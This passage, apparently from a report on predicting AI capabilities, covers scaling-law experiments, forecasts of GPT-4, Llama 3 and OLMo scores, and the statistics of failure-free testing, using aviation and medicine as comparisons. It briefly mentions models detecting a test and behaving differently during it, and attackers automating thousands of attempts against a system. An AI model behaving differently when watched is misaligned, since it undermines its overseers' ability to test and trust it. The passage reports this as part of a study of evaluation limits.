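Each output is the parity of three of the 16 bits, and a network that uses only two of the three can do no better than chance, because the third makes the answer 0 or 1 with equal probability. There are 560 possible groups of three, and a head that attends to the wrong one gets little indication of how to improve. The loss therefore stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network found the right bits for another output. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the right bits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once.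 With eight relevant bits for each output instead of three, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without this help but learned the task in fewer than 1,000 with it.

The effect of enlarging a network depended on what was added. More attention heads made the parity task easier, and Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches separately. If each head had, for illustration, an independent 5% chance of finding a pattern, at least one of 8 heads would find it 34% of the time, and at least one of 32 heads 81% of the time. This would explain why the share of successful runs rises with size. But extra layers made the parity task harder. A one-layer network solved it reliably, while networks with 8 or 12 layers failed to solve it within 10,000 steps. More layers did help on another artificial task, which required working out a hidden rule from earlier examples.

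### Rare tasks and interference

Language models learn many tasks at once, unlike the parity networks, which trained on only one. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that small models fail at some tasks because training on common tasks keeps overwriting what they learn about rare ones.

Huang and colleagues first ask whether a small model could catch up with a larger one by training on more data. Scaling laws suggest that it often could not. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, for instance, a model with fewer than about 3 billion parameters could not reach the loss of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, even with unlimited data. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the power law might not hold when extrapolated that far.

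To find out what the small model misses, they analyzed a simple network that learns several tasks and has room for only N features. The best such network keeps the N features with the highest utility,

utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature within it.

In a hypothetical example, one task supplies 95% of the data and another 5%, and the features of each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of the common task have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the first feature of the rare task has 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore learns nothing lasting about the rare task, although four features would be plenty if it trained on that task alone. A network with room for five also learns the rare task's main feature.

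Rare examples change the small network, but it still has features of the common task to learn, and the gradients from that task soon push it back. A larger network has almost fully learned the common task, so those gradients are weak and the network keeps what it learned from one rare example until the next arrives. Huang and colleagues tested this by holding back the rare examples and then presenting them in one large batch, keeping their total number the same. Longer gaps between rare examples hurt networks of every width, but affected small ones most.

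They then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with an artificial task mixed in, either modular addition or comparing two items in a hidden order. They varied how often the task's examples appeared, from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. The larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies and did well on new examples, so they had not just memorized the training examples. Bunching the comparison examples together made them harder to learn here too.

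To look for interference, Huang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the comparison task. Cosine similarity is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. With 20 million parameters, it was 0.10 and varied widely between batches. With a billion, it was almost exactly zero and varied much less, so ordinary text hardly disturbed the task. This is weaker evidence than the training runs because it covers only one task and a selected set of neurons.

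Interference might also explain why Lee and colleagues' larger network was better at addition when sums were mixed with Shakespeare, though nobody has tested this. If so, adding more sums to the mixture could have had the same effect as enlarging the network. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising the frequency of a task may sometimes be more efficient than training a bigger model. They don't claim that interference fully explains the advantage of larger models, which can also represent more functions and learn more from each example.

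### From small models to frontier models

The theory of discrete skills assumes that large models improve suddenly, and these experiments offer a plausible mechanism. An ability can depend on several internal parts that are useless separately, and a model may learn the last one at an unpredictable point in training. But Baherwani and colleagues studied only elementary tasks, in models with at most 410 million parameters. A frontier model that writes a program or a legal argument probably combines many abilities, and nobody knows whether its failures often come from a single missing attention pattern.

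Two of the studies come close to a formula for the size at which a network will succeed. Song and Ye estimate that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, storing half of the division table for a clock with 113 hours, which is 6,328 answers of about 6.8 bits each, would take about 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks that solved the task had slightly fewer. This close match is surprising because a network that has learned the rule does not need to store the answers.

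From networks trained on clocks with up to 139 hours, Song and Ye also predicted that no network size would consistently show a delay between memorizing and generalizing on clocks with more than about 168 hours. They then trained networks on clocks with 197 and 199 hours, and no size they tried showed a delay with all ten seeds. The prediction was correct, but it was about the delay, not about whether the networks would learn to divide.

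The other formula comes from Huang and colleagues' simple network, which begins to learn a rare task once it has room for every feature with a higher utility. To apply the formula to a language model, a developer would need to know the frequency and importance of every feature that competes for space. Huang and colleagues used artificial tasks partly because they could not reliably count how often a natural task occurs in pretraining text, where it can take many forms. They also left complexity out of their language-model experiments because it is difficult to define for a natural task.

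## Forecasts of larger models checked against results

Most attempts to forecast the task scores of full-sized language models extend a curve without considering what happens inside the network. How much a successful forecast proves depends on what the forecasters knew when they made it. A curve fitted after the fact shows only that some formula matches existing results. A held-out test, in which researchers fit the curve to small models and check it against larger ones, is harder to pass. But the larger models' scores often exist already, so researchers can try several formulas and keep the one that works. An advance forecast prevents this because it is recorded before anyone has seen the result.

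### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known advance forecasts appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). For the loss, OpenAI fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models trained in the same way, where C is training compute and c is the floor. None of them had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI forecast the final loss on a collection of its own code that was not in the training data. The forecast was very accurate.

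The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. OpenAI recorded it before training ended, using only information from before training began and models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, the formula is

average of −log(pass rate) = αC^(−k).

Suppose a small model has a typical pass rate of 1%, so the negative natural log of its pass rate is 4.6. If the exponent k is 0.2, a thousand times the compute reduces this to 1.16, which is a pass rate of 31%. If k is 0.25, the pass rate is 44%. These values of k are invented, but they show that a forecaster has to know the exponent precisely.

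OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reports that the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, with the main exception of the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

OpenAI used only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. The formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined when a model never solves a problem, and very low pass rates are hard to measure. OpenAI suspected that the formula also holds for the hardest problems, but did not test this. The forecast therefore estimated how often GPT-4 would solve problems that much smaller models could already solve occasionally. It did not cover problems that the smaller models had never solved.

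The formula also uses the geometric mean of the pass rates, which can differ from the test score. For two problems with pass rates of 100% and 1%, the geometric mean is 10%, but a model would get about half of such problems right. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, training compute or data. The company said it planned to record forecasts for various abilities before future large training runs, and hoped that other developers would do the same.

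### From compute to loss to accuracy

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast in two steps. The first relates training compute to the task loss, which measures how improbable a model finds the correct answers to the test questions. The second relates the task loss L to accuracy with an S-shaped curve,

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

When the loss is high, accuracy stays near b, the level expected from guessing. It rises as the loss falls past L₀ and levels off near a + b.

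For the first step, Meta used models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP and extended the line to the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of its largest model, a factor of 3,800. For the second, it added the older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. Meta therefore had to extend the S-shaped curve much less far than the line for the loss. The forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, was only slightly too low.

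Meta says the method gives forecasts before pretraining begins, but it gives no date for its ARC Challenge forecast, so it is safest to treat this one as a held-out test. The forecast covers only one benchmark, and the result is not very surprising, since GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% on ARC Challenge in 2023.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a broader held-out test in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Training all 16 small models took less than 1% of the compute used for the two large ones. The 13-billion-parameter model alone took about 200 times as much compute as the largest of the small runs. For the first step of the forecast, they used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula,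 which has separate terms for model size and data.

The forecasts for both models were within 2 percentage points of the true values on four of the eight tasks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. The average error across all eight was about 4 points. The table shows errors for the 7-billion-parameter model as a percentage of the true value. The middle column shows the S-shaped curve's error when it was given the model's actual task loss.

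| Task | Error in forecast loss | Error in accuracy, given the true loss | Error in accuracy, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |

On ARC Challenge, the task that Meta had forecast so well, the two errors added up. On BoolQ they partly cancelled, so the final forecast looks excellent even though the predicted loss was well off, which shows that a single accurate forecast can be luck. Bhagia and colleagues had excluded BoolQ from their eight main tasks because its results were too noisy.

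Bhagia and colleagues also tried replacing the task loss with the loss on ordinary web text. The forecast error fell from 16.9% to 1.4% on ARC Challenge but rose from 1.4% to 4.5% on HellaSwag. Choosing the better loss for each task after seeing the results would make forecasting look much more accurate than it could have been in advance. Bhagia and colleagues recommend the task loss as a general rule. They also found that developers can check beforehand how much a task's loss fluctuates between the last few checkpoints of the largest of the small models. If it fluctuates a lot, the forecast for that task is likely to be poor.

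Predicting accuracy directly from model size and data, without first predicting an intermediate loss, gave average errors of more than 30 points. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study that had more success with a direct formula, which uses two constants to relate accuracy to compute. However, this result is a fit rather than a forecast, and the formula works only for tasks on which models already beat chance.

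Bhagia and colleagues were similarly restricted to a test format in which software calculates the loss of each possible answer and takes the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. In the more usual format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter, but models do no better than chance until they have several billion parameters. The small models' scores in that format would have provided almost nothing to extrapolate from.

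### Why the correct answer is not enough

The two-step method tracks how probable the model finds the correct answer, but a multiple-choice score also depends on the wrong ones. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined the effect in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, an after-the-fact analysis of five model families and twelve benchmarks. They followed the calculation from the probability of the correct answer to the final score. The test software first compares that probability with the probabilities of the other options,

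share of the correct answer = p(correct) / (sum of p over all options),

and then gives credit if the correct answer has the largest share.

Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1% and the most likely wrong answer 0.05%. A larger model gives them 1% and 2%. The larger model gives the correct answer ten times the probability, so its task loss is lower, but it now gets the question wrong. Both probabilities can rise together, for example because the larger model is better at recognizing which answers are plausible.

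On ARC Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. When that probability was measured relative to the wrong options, this was true for only about 40%. Scoring answers as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and others had used to smooth out apparent jumps, did not restore the correlation because it also depends on the wrong answers.

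Fluctuations in the probabilities of wrong answers don't average out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another may change whether a question is marked correct, depending on whether either was close in probability to the correct answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong answer to every question, but have not shown that this can be done. At a given probability for the correct answer, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

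Bhagia and colleagues tried an intermediate loss that takes the wrong answers into account. For the smaller target model, it raised the forecast error on MMLU from 1.3% to 18.3%, though it helped on some other tasks. The explanation seems right, but forecasters have not yet been able to make much use of it.

### When equal loss means equal ability

Any forecast that uses loss to predict abilities assumes that two models with the same loss will have about the same abilities. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), cited by Lourie and colleagues, found that this holds as long as the pretraining data are the same, even when the models differ in size, hyperparameters, architecture or tokenizer. This finding agrees with the results of Du and colleagues. It also gives developers a reason to judge a new architecture by its loss, since a lower loss on the same data should bring better abilities.

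The condition about data affects Meta's forecast because its S-shaped curve combined the new small models with Llama 2, which had different training data and a different tokenizer. The forecast for ARC Challenge was still good, but forecasts for other tasks might not be.

The correspondence also holds only approximately, and mainly for overall scores. Van der Wal and colleagues found that models that differ only in their random seed can have similar average scores and still disagree on many individual questions. Developers also can't use the correspondence to predict which abilities come with a loss that no model has yet reached on those data.

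### Fine-tuning small models to reveal an ability early

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) addressed the case that OpenAI had left out, a task on which every available model performs at chance. They fine-tuned pretrained models, which means training them further on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model begins to succeed at a higher pretraining loss than one that only sees a few examples in its prompt. With more fine-tuning examples, it begins to succeed at a still higher loss.

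They described the score of a model with pretraining loss L by

score = B + A · max(E − L, 0).

The score stays at B until the loss falls below E, then rises in a straight line. With D fine-tuning examples, the starting point is roughly

E(D) = m + k(log D)^r.

The method is to fine-tune many checkpoints of a small model on different amounts of data (D), fit the constants, and then reduce D to the few examples a prompt can hold. This forecasts the loss at which a model will begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

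In a held-out test, Snell and colleagues fitted the formulas to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and compared the forecasts with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion. They used four tasks: MMLU, the math word problems of GSM8K, the everyday knowledge questions of CommonsenseQA, and the grammaticality judgments of CoLA. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss. That tolerance is fairly generous, since the calculated difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla was only 0.056, though on different text.

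The researchers tested how early the method works by removing the best checkpoints and forecasting again. On MMLU, they could forecast the point at which models begin to succeed from models with 4.3 times less compute than the first to succeed. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. These factors are approximate, since one GSM8K forecast between two successful ones just missed the target. The method also correctly forecast which of two training texts would produce success on MMLU earlier.

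Snell and colleagues then made a forecast in advance. The three Llama 2 models had solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, and the largest had solved only 0.16%. Snell and colleagues predicted that if Meta continued to scale up on the same data, models would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta's next large model had 405 billion parameters, within that range, but it does not test the forecast because Meta had increased the training data from 1.8 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion, 17% of them code.

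Nobody knows why fine-tuning has this effect. It may speed up a change inside the network that would have happened anyway, or reveal an ability that the network already has but does not use. Snell and colleagues warn that the method could work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as long assignments carried out by an AI agent.

### Learning from earlier training runs

All these methods assume a particular shape for the curve. Because task scores follow many different trends, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to forecast them without a fixed formula. The network has 19.5 million parameters and learned from 144 earlier training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, which were evaluated repeatedly on 66 tasks. For a new run, it forecasts how task scores will develop from the scores so far and the probabilities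 that the model gives to 256,000 tokens of text.

Hu and colleagues tested the network on runs it had not been trained on, including some with new training data, larger models and a design that is not a pure transformer. The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves of the kind that Meta used, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curves, but not the network, the model's true future loss. The curves' errors were about four times as large for the new model families as for runs that differed only in their random seed.

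About 90% of the improvement came from dropping the fixed formula and using the earlier scores, and the rest came from using the individual token probabilities. The network's uncertainty estimates were also nearly accurate, since ranges that should have contained 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%. The network correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the better score on a task 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curves and 50% for chance.

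An error of 2 points is less impressive on tasks where scores hardly vary. On Social IQa, a test about everyday social situations, always guessing the average score of the earlier runs gave an error of only 2.4 points, compared with 0.8 for the network.

Hu and colleagues gave their method the first 20% of each training run it forecast, so the method as tested can help a developer decide whether to finish a run but not what size of model to start training. It covers only tasks with a fixed set of answers. The largest model they tested it on had 12 billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models probably have.

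The forecasts differ greatly in how far they reach.

| Forecast | Kind of check | Compute relative to the data used | Could the smaller models already do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss | Advance forecast | At least 10,000 times | Not a task |
| GPT-4, programming problems | Advance forecast | At least 1,000 times | Occasionally |
| Llama 3, ARC Challenge | Held-out test | 3,800 times for the loss, about 50 for accuracy | Yes, counting Llama 2 |
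| Bhagia and colleagues | Held-out test | About 80 and 200 times | To some extent |
| Hu and colleagues | Held-out test | Up to 5 times, within one run | Varies by task |
| Snell and colleagues | Held-out test | 1.9 to 4.3 times | No |

The distances are not strictly comparable, but the drop in the last row is large. Compute grew a hundredfold between early GPT generations, so a warning at a quarter of the necessary compute would have come well after a developer had committed to the next generation.

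### Whether reinforcement learning scales predictably

Every method so far forecasts the results of pretraining. Reinforcement learning has its own curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied them in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They described a model's pass rate R after an amount of compute C by

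R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling that the run approaches, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

In a held-out test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and extended it to 100,000. The run followed the forecast closely. This extrapolation is much shorter than those in the pretraining forecasts, and a curve near its ceiling is easier to extend. Suppose the pass rate starts at 30%, the ceiling is 60%, B is 1 and half the gain comes by 10,000 hours. The pass rate is then 55% at 50,000 hours and 57% at 100,000, so a forecast of no change would be off by only 2 points.

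Some training methods had different ceilings, and one that was ahead early could end up behind. Other choices changed only how fast a run approached its ceiling. A developer who compares two methods after a short run may therefore choose the wrong one. Fitting the curve gives some protection against this mistake.

The regularity held for stable training methods, and the test problems came from the same source as the training problems. Researchers can use the curve to predict that a model will get better at that kind of mathematics, but not whether the training will help it with law or medicine, or whether a larger network would reach a higher maximum performance. Reinforcement learning thus seems predictable in a narrower sense than pretraining.

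### Trends across released models

Forecasters outside AI companies usually can't see training runs, so they extend trends across released models. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, Epoch fitted a trend of about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024.

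GPT-5 scored 150 on this index in August 2025. A trend of 15 points a year predicts a score of about 166 for the best model 13 months later, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 167. The older trend of about 8 points a year predicts about 159. Both calculations were made after the fact, but they show that a trend can hold for a year and that a trend fitted before the pace changes can be badly wrong.

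METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Its 80% horizon, the same measure for tasks it completes 80% of the time, is shorter. If the odds of success halve whenever the length of the task doubles, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

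METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The estimated doubling time depends on which models are included. The table starts from 320 minutes and applies three doubling times from that analysis. It does not correct for an error METR later found, which had raised recent horizons by up to about a fifth.

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon one year later |
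|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | About 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | About 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 92 hours |

Later estimates are closer to the middle row. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. But METR's current tasks can't show which forecast is right, because all three forecasts in the table are above 16 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above that length are unreliable. METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

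These trends are also weak evidence about the effect of network size, because developers changed many other things between models. The trend lines show how quickly the industry improves its models through all methods combined.

### What a steady average conceals

The same steady rise in an index can come from very different changes in individual abilities. If an index averages ten tests, and each year models go from 0% to 100% on one of them, the index rises by exactly 10 points a year, though models could master the tests in any of 3,628,800 orders. Someone who knew only the index could forecast next year's value exactly, but not which test models would master next.

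In practice, models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes a 2024 study that reduced the benchmark scores of about 100 public models to a few underlying dimensions. Performance on reasoning and agent tasks could be predicted from these dimensions. To place a new task's difficulty on such a scale, however, forecasters need some models that succeed at it and some that fail. If every model scores zero, forecasters can't tell whether the task is slightly too hard or far too hard.

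Experts can draw on more than a trend line when they forecast a particular benchmark, but they can still be far off. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median AI expert predicted a score of 14% on one coding benchmark, but a model scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, though one benchmark can't establish how large the bias is.

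## What tests can establish when there is no predictive theory

Forecasts of particular abilities are so uncertain that developers learn most of what they know about a model by testing it after training. Tests don't require a theory, and they are enough for many purposes. But they provide much weaker evidence about rare failures, uses that differ from the test, and the next model.

### What a run without failures shows

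Consider a system that gets through n trials without failing. If the trials are independent and representative of later use, and the system fails each one with probability p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand trials without a failure therefore give an upper bound of 0.3%, and showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million. If one trial fails, the number needed to establish the same bound rises by more than half.

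| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

If the true failure rate were above the bound, at least 95% of such tests would produce at least one failure. But many systems that meet the requirement would also fail the test. A system that fails half as often as the requirement allows would finish without a failure only 22% of the time.

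Hanley and Lippman-Hand recommended the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If an operation causes no complications in 30 patients, the upper bound on its complication rate is still about 10%.

Error rates as low as one in a million matter for software with many users. A chatbot that answered 100 million questions a day and made a serious error in one in a million would make 100 serious errors a day. Running 3 million trials is practical for short tasks with answers that software can check. If 10,000 copies of a model each completed one trial a minute, the test would take five hours. Marking is harder when the answers need human judgement. If an expert needed ten minutes to mark each answer, marking 3 million answers would take 250 experts a year.

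### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures, so testers with one copy would wait, on average, more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

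Butler and Finelli also examined whether a program's reliability could be extrapolated from earlier repairs instead of tested directly. In an earlier experiment, programmers had repaired a program one bug at a time, and its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale, the points lay roughly on a straight line. Extending the line suggests that the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing. Like a scaling law, the line summarizes the measured range, and nobody could check whether it continued to failure rates that low.

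Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for t hours without failing. The observer should then believe that it will run for another s hours with probability

t / (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of running another 1,000 hours without one is 50%, and the chance of running another million is about one in a thousand. Someone who wants to be confident of a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand must have had nearly all of that confidence before the test began.

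Engineers can gain confidence in a bridge or a pump from a tested theory of how the design behaves, and from safety margins. Littlewood and Strigini found that these help much less with software, where failures come from design mistakes and can depend on an unusual combination of inputs. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

One response is to build systems that people can analyze. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend keeping the number of interacting components low enough for an accurate reliability calculation. A neural network with billions of interacting parameters is very far from meeting this recommendation.

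Most uses of neural networks don't need the reliability of an aircraft, and a few hundred trials can establish that a system works 99% of the time. That standard is stricter than the 50% and 80% success rates METR uses to define its time horizons. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even civil aviation excluded software faults from its usual limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours.

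### When the test differs from the use

The 3/n bound can be badly wrong if its assumptions fail. A test might contain 10,000 questions that a program generated from 50 templates. If a model answers either all of a template's questions correctly or none of them, the test amounts to 50 trials, and the upper bound is about 6%, not 0.03%.

A test can also contain a different mix of cases from real use. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and on 20% of an unusual kind. If the unusual kind makes up 0.1% of the test but 5% of real use, the model will fail 0.12% of the time in the test and 1.1% of the time in use. Adding questions from the same source would only make the estimate of 0.12% more precise.

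OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some of the company's staff began using a model trained for long-running tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from those failures, and added monitoring before it restored limited access. The model's persistence was part of the problem, because a model that keeps working on a difficult task has more opportunities to do something unwanted.

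People who want to misuse a system don't choose their requests at random. An attack that works once in 10,000 attempts would probably not appear in a test of 1,000 attempts, but someone who automated 30,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Systems with equal scores can also behave differently outside the test. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained groups of networks that differed only in their random seed. Image classifiers with almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs varied much more on corrupted ones, such as pixelated images. Networks that were about equally good at detecting eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data. A developer could not tell from the ordinary test score which of these networks would cope with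 the new conditions. Extra tests can distinguish them, but only under conditions that somebody has thought to test.

A model may also detect a test and behave differently during it, so OpenAI asks developers in its training guidelines to track whether this happens, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

### A larger successor is a different system

A developer who trains a larger network after a failed test can't assume that evidence collected on the old network applies to the new one. Littlewood and Strigini discuss this problem in ordinary software, where even a small repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. They cite the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a major outage in January 1990. AT&T traced the outage to a fault in software it had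 installed about a month earlier.

Engineers in other fields reduce this risk by redesigning the weakest part of a product, testing that part separately and leaving the rest alone. This gives them good reason to think the product has not become less reliable. A larger network usually has no unchanged parts, because its training starts again from random parameters.

The larger network will usually be better on average, but it can still fail on requests that the smaller one handled correctly. If the smaller network fails on 1% of requests and the larger one on 0.5%, all of the larger one's failures could be of this kind, and users may have come to rely on the answers they lose. On tasks with inverse scaling, the larger network is worse overall.

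Repeating the old tests on the new model will reveal many of these losses, but not abilities that nobody has thought to test. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that he expects further improvements in text prediction to bring powerful new abilities. He does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them yet.

### The alchemy debate

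Machine learning researchers argued publicly about the lack of theory in December 2017. In a speech at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, Ali Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting an award for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. He acknowledged that alchemists had made useful discoveries about metals, glass, dyes and medicines, but said they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service but not for systems that affect health care or public debate. One of his examples was a network that stopped training properly after another team changed how the software rounded numbers.

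Yann LeCun, one of the developers of LeNet-5 and then head of AI research at Facebook, replied within days that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that useful inventions almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also called Rahimi's attitude dangerous, saying that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than a decade, despite good evidence that they worked, because theorists could not guarantee that training would succeed.

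The history LeCun cites is a good reason not to wait for a theory before using a method, and AlexNet is a strong example. But that history doesn't answer Rahimi's worry about reliability, because engineers who don't know which details matter can't tell when a working system is about to fail.

Rahimi asked for simple experiments as well as simple theorems, so researchers could do much of what he wanted without a full theory. Later work on scaling laws supports him, since Porian and colleagues explained a dispute over them with controlled experiments on small networks.

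### Steam boilers and medicines

Simon and colleagues also compare deep learning to steam engines and aircraft, but they do so to support the expectation that a theory will follow. They add that aerodynamic theory then led to better aircraft. The steam engine is a less encouraging precedent for safety. Boilers on American steamboats exploded so often that an 1852 law required inspectors to test high-pressure boilers with water at one and a half times the working pressure.

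A boiler that holds at a high pressure will almost always hold at a lower one, so inspectors could cover many easier conditions with a single hard test, without needing thermodynamics. Neural networks have no such scale of difficulty. For example, the network that Lee and colleagues trained on one-digit and three-digit sums failed on two-digit ones. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software, which usually fails because of particular combinations of events rather than too much of a measurable stress.

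Medicines are a better comparison, because regulators approve them mainly on the results of trials. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and John Vane explained how it relieves pain only in 1971. A randomized trial can show whether patients who take a drug do better than those who don't, even if nobody knows how the drug works.

A drug is a fixed molecule, so a trial of it is evidence about every later tablet. A chemist who changes the molecule needs new trials, much as a developer needs new tests for a larger network. Trials also miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, 74% of trials with 3,000 patients will include no case of it, so regulators keep collecting reports after approval.

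The medical precedent therefore supports careful trials, gradual release and continued monitoring. The precedent is weaker where one failure could cause great harm before anyone can react. Most side effects appear in one patient at a time, and a regulator can withdraw the drug, but millions of copies of a model can share a fault and malfunction in the same hour.

### Trusting a process because of its record

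Philosophers have studied the more general problem of whether anyone can be justified in believing a result that no person can follow step by step. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that people can be justified in believing the results of computer simulations, whose calculations are far too long for a person to check. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that people have good reason to believe a result if the process that produced it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence for this can come from checks on the program, comparisons with measurements, tests of whether the result holds under small changes in the assumptions, the history of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

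Good test results support much ordinary use of neural networks. If a translation system has done well on millions of everyday sentences, its users have good grounds to trust it with another such sentence, even though nobody can explain how the system works.

A weather simulation calculates the consequences of physical laws that scientists already trust, and experts can check whether the program solves the equations correctly. A language model that gives legal or medical advice has no such equations, so trust in it depends more on its track record.

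It is also hard to say which record counts. The record of one model does not cover its successor, while the record of a company's training methods may include only a few comparable models. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a method that has succeeded in all n of its uses so far. For someone who began with no opinion about the method, the probability that it will succeed next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

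After ten successes out of ten, the estimated chance that the next project succeeds is 92%, so the chance of failure is one in twelve. This estimate assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini say nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. Outsiders may also see too few of the failures, as with the case histories.

### Systems that are grown

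Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a much more pessimistic conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe modern AI systems as grown, not crafted. Engineers write the program that adjusts the parameters, but nobody chooses the parameters or understands most of what they do. Developers can therefore know how to grow such a system without knowing how it will behave.

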